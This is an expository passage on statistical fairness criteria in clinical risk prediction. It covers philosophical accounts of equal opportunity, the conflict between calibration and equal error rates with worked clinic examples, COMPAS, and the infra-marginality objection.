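Heidari and colleagues doubt that the criterion deserves the name. They argue that a label reflects at best the current state of affairs, which past injustice may have shaped. Luck also affects labels. Suppose two borrowers manage their money equally carefully until both lose their jobs. One defaults, while the other's parents cover the payments, so the two get different labels even though they behaved alike.

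People can also get the same label in different ways. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* describes an internship that requires fluent Spanish. Some applicants may have learned it by choosing Spanish classes at school, and others by growing up in a Spanish-speaking home. Both groups are equally qualified, but a luck egalitarian would not conclude from this that they are equally deserving.

The difficulty grows when base rates differ. The Rawlsian formula assumes that circumstances have not influenced effort. If one racial group repays less often than another, a lender who treats repayment as effort must explain the gap without reference to inherited wealth, schooling or discrimination. Roemer's method corrects for such influences, but it leads to a different statistical criterion. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives the example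 of a college that compares applicants by their percentile within their own group. If the college admits everyone above the 80th percentile, it admits a fifth of each group and so satisfies demographic parity.

Heidari and colleagues connect luck egalitarianism with equal predictive values instead, by treating predicted risk as the measure of what people deserve. In their example, the law punishes equally dangerous drunk drivers alike, whether or not they crash, because luck largely determines who crashes. If luck also largely determines which of several equally risky borrowers default, a lender should compare people with the same risk, rather than people with the same eventual outcome as equal true positive rates require.

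Arif Khan and colleagues reject the Rawlsian reading altogether. They argue that Rawls was concerned with people's chances over a lifetime, so no single decision can satisfy his principle. Williams's warrior society supports their argument. If its test of strength never errs, the test satisfies equalised odds even though every warrior still comes from a rich family.

They place Hardt and colleagues' criterion under a more modest doctrine, which the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls "formal-plus" equality of opportunity. This doctrine requires that a test's errors not differ systematically between groups, and Fishkin would give bonus points to applicants whose future performance the test underestimates. The criterion fits this doctrine imperfectly, because Fishkin's bonus points are meant to make predictions more accurate. The clinic's score is already calibrated within both groups, so it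 underestimates neither group, and equalising the odds raised the clinic's expected loss.

*Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter on the moral basis of statistical criteria, links equal error rates to a "middle view" of equality of opportunity. On this view, institutions that make important decisions, such as college admissions, should partly compensate for earlier injustice. The link is loose, and the chapter calls equal error rates the hardest criterion to connect rigorously to any moral notion.

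The criterion still requires that, in a single decision, people who in fact qualify have the same chance of selection in every group. Even this can conflict with the principle of careers open to talents, because selectors see only evidence of who qualifies. For example, the clinic's equalised-odds lottery equalises the chances of people who are actually ill by giving different chances to people who look equally likely to be ill.

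The criterion also does not account for who reaches the decision. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that parity criteria still hold if a random half of one group never applies. Under the adjusted rule, the clinic treats 62 of the 150 ill members of group 2. If a random half of the group could not reach the clinic, it would treat about 31 of the 75 ill members who could. The true positive rate would still be 41.4%, but only about a fifth of all the group's ill members would get treatment. Rawls and Williams would count the missing half's lack of access as a failure of opportunity.

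### Need in place of merit

In lending, Y = 1 means repaying the loan, and one can at least argue that this reflects well on the borrower. In the clinic, it means being ill, and people don't earn treatment by falling ill. A luck egalitarian would usually class illness as a circumstance, meaning bad luck for which society should compensate people. Heidari and colleagues' mapping uses the label to represent effort, so applying it here would mean holding patients accountable for their bad luck.

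The comparison can still hold if need replaces merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Britain's "postcode lottery", in which patients' access to some drugs and treatments depends on where they live. People who object to it think that access should depend on need rather than address, and they can think so without believing that any patient has earned treatment.

Philosophers and modellers disagree about whether the criterion still counts as equality of opportunity. Arif Khan and colleagues apply the doctrine only to goods that people receive for some relevant qualification. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, argue that equal error rates match Rawls's principle in medicine because they give people with similar medical needs a similar chance of being correctly identified. This stretches Rawls's principle, which he applied to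 jobs and public offices. But even without his authority, it is reasonable that two people who equally need a specialist should be equally likely to see one.

A medical example from Heidari and colleagues shows why need has to be considered explicitly. They imagine an invasive examination that benefits patients who have a suspected disease and harms those who do not. They reason that everyone deserves the right decision, and therefore the same benefit, so ill patients should have the same chance of getting the examination whatever their race, and well patients the same chance of avoiding it. That is equalised odds, but it does not follow from their formula. If everyone deserves the same benefit and benefits from a correct decision, the formula requires only equal accuracy. By that standard our clinic favours group 2, where its overall accuracy is higher even though it misses a larger share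 of the ill patients. Equalised odds follows only if we compare ill patients with ill patients from the start, because their illness gives them a claim to treatment.

Need also differs from merit in ways that a yes-or-no label hides. One patient may be sicker than another or stand to gain more from treatment, but the true positive rate counts a mild case and a fatal one equally. Wang and colleagues partly address this by using the time until an event, such as kidney failure, instead of a yes-or-no outcome. For pairs of people, including pairs from different groups, they measure how often a model assigns the higher risk to the person who has the event first. Even then, someone must decide whether the recorded outcome reflects what patients need.

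Patients' responsibility for their illness affects what they deserve more than what they need. A smoker and a non-smoker with the same lung cancer may need the same operation, although a strict luck egalitarian might say the smoker has a weaker claim to it.

### Which error rate matters depends on what a flag brings

*Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) calls a prediction "polar" when the people it concerns would always prefer a high score or always a low one. Borrowers always want a better credit rating. Patients want a high score when it brings a scarce service that could help them, such as an organ transplant or a place in intensive care. They want a low one when a high score can lead to quarantine or an investigation for child abuse.

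When doctors flag a patient for referral to a kidney specialist, the patient gets care they want. Doctors use the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which estimates a patient's risk of progressing to kidney failure, to decide whom to refer first. If they don't flag a patient who will progress, that patient may miss early treatment. The true positive rate is the share of patients who will progress that doctors flag. Equal opportunity requires this rate to be the same across groups, so it protects the patients who need referral.

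When places are scarce, patients from different groups also compete with each other. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier measure for this, xAUC, which is the probability that a person from one group who has the outcome scores higher than a person from another group who does not. If we count ties as half, xAUC in our clinic is 0.78 for an ill member of group 1 against a well member of group 2, but 0.65 for an ill member of group 2 against a well member of group 1. In a queue ordered by score, ill members of group 2 would more often wait behind people from the other group who do not need the place.

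In involuntary psychiatric commitment, a flag burdens the patient. If the clinic's table described a model that predicts which patients will harm someone, and the hospital detained everyone with a score of 0.6, it would detain 80 of the 800 harmless patients in group 1 (10%) and 40 of the 850 in group 2 (4.7%). Group 2 had the stronger complaint about missed care when a flag meant treatment, but here harmless members of group 1 are more likely to be wrongly detained.

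Equalizing true positive rates would not help harmless patients who are detained. It would only ensure that the hospital detained the same share of dangerous patients in each group. Hardt and colleagues' definition avoids this problem if the developer codes the outcomes as they intended, with Y = 1 for the "advantaged" outcome. Here, Y = 1 would mean being harmless and Ŷ = 1 would mean staying free. Equal opportunity under this coding is the same as equal false positive rates when Y = 1 means being dangerous. The same applies when a flag leads to denial of care. If doctors use predictions of death to decide when intensive treatment is futile, a false positive is a patient who would have survived.

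The two errors need not matter equally for fairness. *Relative notions of fairness* makes this point about bail. Detaining people who would not have reoffended is an injustice to them, so it matters if this happens more often in one group. Releasing people who go on to reoffend endangers the public, but that harm depends on the total number of such errors, not on how they are divided between groups.

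Many medical decisions are not polar, meaning that the patient benefits from an accurate score rather than a high one. Our clinic's treatment, for example, helps ill patients and harms well ones. Both kinds of error therefore harm the patient, but equal opportunity covers only missed diagnoses. Paulus and Kent hold that fairness concerns do not arise in such cases, because doctor and patient share a goal, although biased data or models may still serve one group worse. They are right that nobody in group 1 gains from the missed diagnoses in group 2. Group 2 may still have a complaint, because its members get a less useful score, but whether unequal error rates wrong them is a separate question.

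### Norman Daniels on health and opportunity

The philosopher Norman Daniels applies Rawls's theory to medicine more directly. Rawls had simplified the theory by assuming that everyone functions normally throughout their lives. Daniels dropped that assumption in *Just Health Care* (1985) and developed the argument further in *Just Health* (2008).

He understands health as normal functioning. Each society has a "normal opportunity range", the set of life plans that reasonable people in it are likely to pursue. A person's fair share is the part of this range that their talents and skills would open to them if they were healthy. Disease and disability reduce this share, and health care has special moral importance because it protects or restores that share. How much a condition matters depends partly on the society. Dyslexia, for instance, closes off more life plans in a society where most work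 requires reading.

Critics object that some care matters for reasons other than opportunity. Pain relief for a dying patient restores few opportunities, but few people would call it unimportant. The theory still gives a clear account of what most health care is for. In his later book, Daniels applied it to other influences on health that societies can control, including education, income and working conditions.

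Opportunity in this sense depends on how healthy people are, and a classification rate describes only one step towards health. In our example, illness is more common in group 1 before the clinic examines anyone. If poor housing or dangerous work explains the difference, group 1 has already lost opportunities unfairly. Equalised odds does not measure that loss, because it compares the groups separately among ill people and among well people.

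A flag's effect on a patient's opportunity also depends on what happens afterward. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* judges fairness by the final decisions clinicians make with an algorithm's help, not by the algorithm's outputs. It therefore defends algorithms that perform better for disadvantaged patients, provided they serve health equity. On Daniels's view, even a fair decision to treat protects opportunity only if the treatment works.

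Suppose the clinic adopts its equalised-odds rule and treats 41.4% of the ill patients in each group. Treatment restores 90% of these patients to normal functioning in group 1 but only 50% in group 2, whose members find it harder to take time off work for follow-up visits. About 75 of the 200 ill people in group 1 (37%) recover through treatment, compared with 31 of the 150 in group 2 (21%). The clinic satisfies Hardt and colleagues' criterion, but an ill person in group 2 is little more than half as likely as one in group 1 to regain the opportunities lost to illness. The clinic could narrow this gap without changing its thresholds, by offering evening appointments.

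## Why equal error rates conflict with calibration

The clinic's score is calibrated within groups, so a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of illness in both group 1 and group 2. The equalised-odds rule gives the groups the same error rates, but treated patients' chance of illness then depends on their group. In group 1, 60% of treated patients are ill (83 of 138), compared with 51% (62 of 121) in group 2, where the clinic also treats some low scorers. Because the groups' base rates differ, any other adjustment of the score that equalised error rates would also have produced such a difference, unless the clinic treated nobody.

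The conflict came to light in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The score's developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at the same rate. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that, given this difference, equal reoffending rates among high-risk defendants made unequal error rates unavoidable.

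### Two lines that meet at perfect prediction

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a risk score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for ill patients in both groups, and the same average score for well patients in both groups.

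The two exceptions are perfect prediction and equal base rates. A perfect score gives 1 to every ill patient and 0 to every well one, so it is calibrated and makes no errors in either group. If base rates are equal, a clinic can give every patient the base rate as their score. That score is calibrated and has the same average in each group, but it is useless for deciding whom to treat.

Requiring equal averages is weaker than requiring equalised odds, so the theorem also rules out having both calibration and equalised odds. It applies to scores from any source, including a doctor's estimates made without an algorithm.

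Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) give a short geometric proof in *On Fairness and Calibration*. They first extend the error rates to scores between 0 and 1. The generalised false positive rate (FPR) is the average score among well patients. The generalised false negative rate (FNR) is the average amount by which ill patients' scores fall short of 1. If every score is 0 or 1, these are the ordinary error rates.

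Now take n patients from one group who all have the score p. Because the score is calibrated, np of them are ill and n(1 − p) are well. Each ill patient falls short of 1 by 1 − p, so their total shortfall is np(1 − p). Each well patient has a score of p, so their scores add up to n(1 − p)p, which is the same number. This is true at every score, so across the whole group the ill patients' total shortfall equals the well patients' total score. In a group with N members and base rate μ, that means

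μN × FNR = (1 − μ)N × FPR,

and therefore

FNR = ((1 − μ) / μ) × FPR.

If we plot FPR on the horizontal axis and FNR on the vertical axis, every calibrated score for a group with base rate μ lies on a line from the origin with slope (1 − μ)/μ. A perfect score is at the origin, and the score that gives everyone the base rate is at the far end. Groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes, which meet only at the origin. Two such groups can therefore have the same FPR and the same FNR only if both scores are perfect.

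The clinic's figures fit the equation.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients' total shortfall | 120 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.9 = 120 | 60 × 0.4 + 90 × 0.9 = 105 |
| Well patients' total score | 80 × 0.6 + 720 × 0.1 = 120 | 40 × 0.6 + 810 × 0.1 = 105 |
| Generalised FNR | 120/200 = 0.60 | 105/150 = 0.70 |
| Generalised FPR | 120/800 = 0.15 | 105/850 = 0.124 |
| FNR divided by FPR | 4 | 5.67 |
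| (1 − base rate) / base rate | 0.80/0.20 = 4 | 0.85/0.15 = 5.67 |

Better features would move each group towards the origin, where both error rates are zero, but along its own line. Until the groups reach the origin, a calibrated score can equalize one of the two error rates between them, but not both.

Kleinberg and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose that more women than men carry some disease, and that a test estimates each person's chance of carrying it. Unless the test is perfect, it must misstate the risk for at least one sex, give healthy people of one sex higher scores on average, or give carriers of one sex higher scores on average. They stress that this applies to risk estimates in any field, and they do not recommend which of the three problems to accept.

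Replacing either criterion with demographic parity does not remove the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration. A calibrated score averages to the base rate, which is 0.20 in group 1 and 0.15 in group 2, so the groups cannot have the same distribution of scores, as demographic parity requires. A clinic can meet both equalised odds and demographic parity only if it is equally likely to flag ill and well patients.

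### The same conflict for yes-or-no predictions

Chouldechova's version concerns flagged patients rather than scores. It links the ordinary false positive rate to the base rate p, the positive predictive value (PPV) and the true positive rate (TPR):

FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × TPR.

The formula comes from counting patients. Among N patients, pN are ill, and the clinic flags pN × TPR of them. For every ill patient it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV well patients. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N well patients gives the false positive rate.

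The formula gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 10% in group 1 and 0.176 × 0.667 × 0.4 = 4.7% in group 2, matching the clinic's records. If the clinic raised group 2's true positive rate to group 1's 60% while keeping the predictive value at 60%, group 2's false positive rate would rise to 7.1%, still below group 1's 10%.

This result has one more exception than the theorem about scores. If a test never flags a well person, its positive predictive value is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, so it can also miss the same share of ill patients in each group. Few clinical models produce no false positives.

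A score can be calibrated in every group and still have different predictive values across groups. Calibration and equal predictive values coincide in the clinic because its score has only two values, one on each side of the threshold. But suppose a calibrated score gave flagged patients either 0.4 or 0.8. The predictive value of a flag would be near 80% in a group where almost all flagged patients scored 0.8 and near 40% in a group where almost all scored 0.4, even though each score would correspond to the same risk in both groups.

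### Keeping calibration and one equal error cost

Kleinberg and colleagues left open when a calibrated score could meet just one of the two conditions on averages. Pleiss and colleagues answered this for any single weighted sum of the two generalised error rates. Their method leaves the group with the higher sum unchanged. In the other group, it replaces the scores of randomly chosen patients with the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated because the proportion of these patients who are ill matches that base rate, which is 20% in group 1, for example. Withholding more scores in this way raises the group's weighted sum.

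To give ill patients the same average score in both groups, the clinic must raise group 1's generalised FNR from 0.60 to 0.70. Giving everyone in group 1 a score of 0.2 would raise it to 0.80, so replacing half of the group's scores with 0.2 is enough. This widens the gap among well patients, because group 1's generalised FPR rises from 0.15 to 0.175 while group 2's stays at 0.124.

The effect on treatment is worse. A score of 0.2 is below the clinic's threshold, so half of the high scorers in group 1 lose their treatment, including 60 ill people. The group's true positive rate falls from 60% to 30%, below group 2's 40%, so equal average scores don't guarantee equal chances of treatment. If the clinic withheld a third of group 1's scores instead of half, both groups would have a true positive rate of 40%. This would satisfy equal opportunity with a calibrated score, but 40 ill people in group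 1 would lose treatment.

Matching the well patients' averages is harder still. Group 2's generalised FPR would have to rise from 0.124 to group 1's 0.15, which is also group 2's base rate. The clinic could reach it only by giving all 1,000 members of group 2 a score of 0.15, and it would then treat none of them. If group 1's generalised FPR were any higher, there would be no solution. Pleiss and colleagues encountered this problem in their test on criminal-justice data.

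The medical experiment used records of 906 adults from four places to predict heart disease, and compared middle-aged adults with older ones. It counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. The original models already had nearly the same weighted error in both age groups, so equalising it while keeping calibration took little change, unlike in the other two experiments. But because only the weighted total was equal, one group could still have a higher rate of missed cases and the other a higher rate of false alarms. Hardt and colleagues' method matched both error rates on the same data but lost calibration.

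Pleiss and colleagues object that their own method equalises costs only by making predictions worse for one group, and that it places the burden on individuals chosen at random. They expect most practitioners to reject randomly withholding information in health care. A different method might spread the burden more evenly within the group, but they prove that no calibrated solution makes fewer errors if the original models cannot be improved. They suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both.

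### How close to equality a calibrated score can come

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximate versions of their three conditions can hold together only if prediction is approximately perfect or base rates are approximately equal. How close to perfect or equal they must be depends on the numbers, so the exact theorem might matter little in practice where a small tolerance removes the conflict.

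The size of the unavoidable gap follows from a fact that Matsui Smola and Smola also use in their proofs: a group's average score is the average among its ill members and the average among its well members, weighted by their shares of the group. Let G be the difference between the groups' average scores (group 1 minus group 2), taken separately among the ill and among the well. For a calibrated score,

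μ₁ × G(ill) + (1 − μ₁) × G(well) = (μ₁ − μ₂) × (FNR₂ + FPR₂).

In the clinic, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 0.824, or about 4.1 percentage points. The actual gaps are 10 points among the ill and 2.6 points among the well. The clinic could bring both gaps to about 4 points by withholding 30% of group 1's scores, but it could not bring both below that without a better score for group 2.

The conflict is therefore mild when base rates are close and becomes more severe as they move apart. But a gap that is small in percentage points can still be large in proportion. Suppose that 2% of one group and 1% of another have a disease, and that a calibrated score has a generalised FNR of 0.5 in both. The generalised FPR is then about 1% in the first group and 0.5% in the second. The difference is half a percentage point, but people without the disease have an average score twice as high in the first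 group as in the second.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, make the strongest case that error rates and predictive value can often be approximately equal across groups at the same time. They let the false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value differ slightly between groups, and count the combinations of values that remain possible. With a tolerance of five percentage points, they find many combinations when the groups' base rates differ by less than 20 points. They find more when base rates are near 50% than when the outcome is rare or very common.

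They also looked for solutions in five real datasets. Among 520 patients from a diabetes hospital in Bangladesh, 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the outcome, and solutions existed only if a model flagged between 5% and 10% of patients. They found no solution for one Ukrainian school examination, where 4% of female and 11% of male students had the outcome.

These experiments establish less than the title suggests. Bell and colleagues gave an optimiser every person's outcome and had it search for a set of people to flag that met the constraints. They reason that if such a set exists, so does a model that selects it, because a function could list the right records. But that function could not classify a new patient. The experiments show that the constraints can be met, but a developer still has to find features that predict well enough to meet them. Bell and colleagues also require only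 equal predictive values, a weaker condition than calibration.

The clinic's earlier adjustment for a five-point tolerance, which treats 150 of the 200 high scorers in group 1, meets their standard because the predictive value stays at 60% in both groups. But it leaves another 30 ill people in group 1 untreated and helps nobody in group 2.

### Calibrated scores with equalised decisions

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) instead requires the scores to be calibrated and only the decisions based on them to have equal error rates. The theorem does not rule this out because it applies to a single output that must satisfy both conditions.

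The clinic can do this with its equalised-odds rule. In group 1, it gives a new score of 0.6 to the 138 patients the rule treats and 0.136 to everyone else. In group 2, it gives 0.514 to the 121 patients the rule treats and 0.1 to everyone else. These scores are calibrated within each group. If the clinic treats everyone who scores above 0.3, it treats exactly the patients the rule selected, so the two groups have equal error rates. As the theorem requires, ill patients' average scores still differ, at 0.33 in group 1 and 0.27 in group 2.

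This does reconcile the two criteria, but the scores stay calibrated because the clinic discards what it knew about some patients. The new scores put 62 of group 1's original high scorers, whose own data indicate a 60% chance of illness, in a pool with an average risk of 13.6%.

Other ways to avoid the conflict change the problem. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* describes a result in which people decide whether to obey a law based partly on how a classifier will treat them. If the evidence about people is equally informative in both groups, the classifier that produces the most compliance also has equal error rates. This result has little bearing on screening, because patients do not decide whether to be ill based on a threshold.

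*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that the theorem need not hold for outcomes that take more than two values. Suppose a hospital predicts length of stay. Minor cases stay one or three days with equal probability, so the model predicts two, and major cases stay 10 or 14 days with equal probability, so it predicts 12. If one group has a larger share of major cases, its average stay is longer. The predictions are imperfect, yet they are calibrated in both groups, and patients with the same actual stay always have the same prediction, whatever their group. But much of clinical prediction concerns yes-or-no outcomes, for which the conflict remains.

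### Why doctors want calibrated scores

Doctors want calibrated scores because treatment thresholds refer to a patient's absolute risk. The 10% threshold for advanced ovarian surgery limits unnecessary operations to nine for each necessary one only if the score is calibrated. If patients in one group who scored 10% had a 5% risk, surgeons would unknowingly perform 19 unnecessary operations on them for each necessary one. Surgeons who knew about the discrepancy would have a reason to interpret the same score differently depending on the patient's group, as Kleinberg and colleagues note.

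Patients also use predicted probabilities. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will succeed. Even if the model ranks couples well, an estimate that is too low can add to their distress, and one that is too high can give them false hope.

Fairness checks based on the AUC cannot detect such errors, because the AUC depends only on how a score ranks patients. If the clinic halved every score, the AUC in each group would stay the same. But the scores would be 0.3 and 0.05, so nobody would be above the threshold and the clinic would treat no one.

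Dominique and colleagues found a case of this in skin cancer detection. They examined the winning algorithm from a 2020 competition on 10,982 skin images. Its AUC was 0.946 for women and 0.951 for men, and they found no significant differences between women and men of similar age. They then trained further models to predict where the algorithm's risk estimates were wrong, tested those predictions on images held back from training, and found miscalibration in at least one subgroup. The algorithm was more prone to overestimate risk than underestimate it, and age was the patient characteristic most closely tied to the errors. With the same test, they also found miscalibration in a second set of 603 images from a New York cancer centre.

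The test had no tolerance for small errors, so it shows that some subgroup receives wrong estimates but not that the errors are large enough to change anyone's care. It also provides little evidence about patients with darker skin, because the first dataset did not record skin tone and the second had too few of these patients for a reliable comparison.

### What a calibrated score can hide

A calibrated score is right on average among the people who receive it, but it may not distinguish between them. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (Garg, Kim and Reingold, 2019) describes a lender that accepts anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. Its score predicts repayment perfectly for one group. It gives every member of the other group 0.5, which is also calibrated because half of them would repay. The lender therefore accepts everyone in the first group who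 would repay, and nobody in the second.

The clinic came close to this when it had to give everyone in group 2 a score of 0.15. That score is perfectly calibrated, but using it would deny treatment to the 60 ill people in group 2 whom the clinic now treats. A developer could produce the same result by neglecting to collect the features that predict illness in group 2, and a calibration check by group would not reveal it.

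A score can also be calibrated for a whole population and wrong for large parts of it. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) presents a method that searches for such subgroups without requiring them to be specified in advance. It repeatedly splits patients by the characteristic along which predictions and outcomes diverge most. Neher and Wolfson applied it to six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data on 30,510 patients from a trial in the early 1990s.

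All six models were generally well calibrated, but one of the more detailed models substantially underestimated the risk for a subgroup of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and a long "time to treatment relief". It also overestimated the risk for 5,993 American patients with less severe signs. Most of the subgroups that the method found involved three or more characteristics, so a comparison by sex or age alone would have missed them. Many of the patterns reappeared in patients whom the search had not used, but Neher and Wolfson treat the subgroups as exploratory and caution that a difference in performance is not by itself unfair.

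Neher and Wolfson also show that calibration is difficult to check once doctors act on a score. If a model correctly identifies high-risk patients and doctors treat them successfully, fewer of them die than predicted, so the model appears to have overestimated their risk. If doctors treat one group more often than another, a well-calibrated model can appear biased. Neher and Wolfson therefore estimate what would have happened to every patient under the same reference treatment, which requires assumptions about why doctors treated some patients differently.

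The way to fix a coarse score is to add information. Garg and colleagues call one calibrated score a refinement of another if it splits patients who shared an old score into finer risk groups whose scores still average to the old one. They prove that if a clinic flags the same share of patients as before, a refinement never lowers the true positive rate or the predictive value and never raises the false positive rate.

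Suppose a new blood test divides the 900 low scorers in group 2, 90 of whom are ill, into two sets. Fifty of them now score 0.6, and 30 of these are ill. The other 850, of whom 60 are ill, now score about 0.07. The clinic keeps its threshold and treats 150 members of group 2, 90 of whom are ill. The group's true positive rate rises from 40% to 60%, the same as in group 1, and its predictive value stays at 60%. The clinic now satisfies equal opportunity with a calibrated score, without withdrawing treatment from anyone in group 1. The false positive rates differ, at 10% in group 1 and 7.1% in group 2, as Chouldechova's formula requires.

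## Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

The clinic's groups have different base rates, so an imperfect score cannot be calibrated within each group and also give both groups the same error rates. This is a moral dilemma only if fairness requires both properties. Several statisticians and philosophers deny that it does. They argue that unequal error rates do not in themselves wrong anybody, so the clinic can ethically keep its calibrated score.

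The argument they reject runs as follows:

1. People who are alike in the respect that matters for a decision should face the same chance of a mistake, whatever their group.
2. In the clinic, what matters is whether a patient is ill.
3. The chance that the clinic misses an ill patient is the share of ill people in her group whom it misses, and the chance that it treats a well patient needlessly is the share of well people in her group whom it treats.

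Conclusion: the clinic should miss the same share of ill people in both groups, and needlessly treat the same share of well people.

Kleinberg and colleagues express the intuition that unequal error rates are unfair when they remark that healthy people in the higher-scoring group did nothing to warrant their higher scores. Almost everyone agrees that like cases should be treated alike. Critics question whether patients should be considered alike based on whether they are ill, which the clinic cannot observe when it decides, and whether a group's error rate is the chance of error that each member faces.

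### Equal treatment of equal risk

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) defend the rival principle that a decision maker should treat people with similar risks similarly, using the most accurate estimates available. Two patients who score 0.6 should then both be treated, even though one may turn out to be well. An ill patient who scores 0.1 may go untreated while an ill patient who scores 0.6 is treated, because the clinic had different evidence about them.

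The principle has a simple justification in expected benefits. The clinic's threshold implies that treatment is worth 7 units to an ill patient and costs a well one 3. A patient with risk r therefore gains, on average,

7r − 3(1 − r) = 10r − 3,

which is positive when r is above 0.3. High scorers gain 3 units on average from treatment, and low scorers would lose 2. A single threshold thus gives every patient the better option on the available evidence. In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) stress that in such cases the best choice for each individual is also the best for the population. This assumes that errors are equally costly for everyone and that treatment is not scarce.

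Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to putting predictive accuracy at the centre of fairness because accuracy bears on what we should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what we do. She describes a mother who found a bat in the house where her baby slept. The paediatrician thought it very unlikely that the baby had rabies but recommended the shots anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. The example shows that a decision depends on the harm of each possible error as well as on probability. A decision threshold already accounts for both, and for rabies it would be close to zero. The example is therefore a reason to choose thresholds carefully, but it does not support choosing them to equalise error rates between two groups.

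### One standard, two error rates

Applying one threshold to accurate risk estimates usually produces unequal error rates across groups. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the risk at which the decision changes, which in the clinic is 0.3 for everybody. An error rate also includes patients far from the margin, so it depends on how risk is distributed within the group.

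The clinic's groups differ only in that 20% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 have the higher score. Since 60% of high scorers are ill in both groups, the true positive rate is

0.20 × 0.6 / 0.20 = 60% in group 1

0.10 × 0.6 / 0.15 = 40% in group 2,

where the last number in each calculation is the base rate. The gap of 20 points arises although the clinic treats equal risks equally.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues found the same effect in survey data on about 15,000 American adults. They estimated each person's risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race, and applied a proposed rule that doctors should screen anyone with a risk of at least 1.5%. In these data, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans have diabetes. Among people who do not have it, the rule would screen 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of White Americans. Asian Americans without diabetes would have unnecessary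 blood tests more often, but only because a larger share of them have a risk of at least 1.5%.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that for almost every collection of continuous risk distributions, the best threshold for patients gives the groups unequal false positive rates. "Almost every" is used in a technical sense, meaning that exceptions are so rare that a tiny change in one group's distribution can destroy the equality. The theorem is less damaging to the criterion than it sounds, because exact equality between two continuous quantities is nearly always a coincidence, and the proof does not establish how large the gaps are. The 12-point gap in the diabetes data is the harder objection to answer for somebody who wants only approximate equality.

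Error rates also change when the mix of people changes. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start to enforce minor drug laws, mainly against Black people. Most of the new defendants pose little risk of violence, so courts release them before trial. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls, although the policy has arguably harmed Black people.

The clinic could reach equalised odds in the same way. Suppose that 900 more members of group 1 attend, none of whom can have the disease because surgeons have already removed the organ it affects, and 75 more members of group 2 attend with symptoms that make their illness certain. The clinic sends the 900 home and treats the 75. Both groups now have a true positive rate of 60% (120 of 200 and 135 of 225) and a false positive rate of 4.7% (80 of 1,700 and 40 of 850). The clinic has not changed any decision about its original 2,000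 patients, and it still leaves 90 ill members of group 2 untreated.

Supporters also claim that the criterion pushes developers to collect better information about the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a higher false positive rate need not mean worse predictions. They modelled violent reoffending in the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute, where police rearrested 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Their score had an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, yet its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then deliberately discarded information by giving high-risk and low-risk Black defendants the same average score. The false positive rates became equal once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

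This result weakens the case for equalising false positive rates alone, which is what equal opportunity requires when a flag means detention. It does less to weaken the case for equalised odds, because discarding information also lowers the share of actual reoffenders whom the court detains, a rate that equalised odds constrains too. Infra-marginality remains a standard objection, and *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) lists it among the known problems with equal error rates.

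### Coins in two rooms

The groups in the clinic and the diabetes data have different base rates, but statistical fairness criteria can also fail when base rates are equal. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a case in which nearly all of them do.

Each person in a group receives a random coin and goes to a randomly chosen room, A or B. The coins have different biases, and each carries a label with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The algorithm ignores the rooms, and no other method can be expected to predict as well.

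Suppose room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, so 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
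| True positive rate | 90% (9 of 10) | 60% (6 of 10) |
| False positive rate | 30% (3 of 10) | 40% (4 of 10) |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 75% (9 of 12) | 60% (6 of 10) |
| Predictions of tails that are right | 87.5% (7 of 8) | 60% (6 of 10) |
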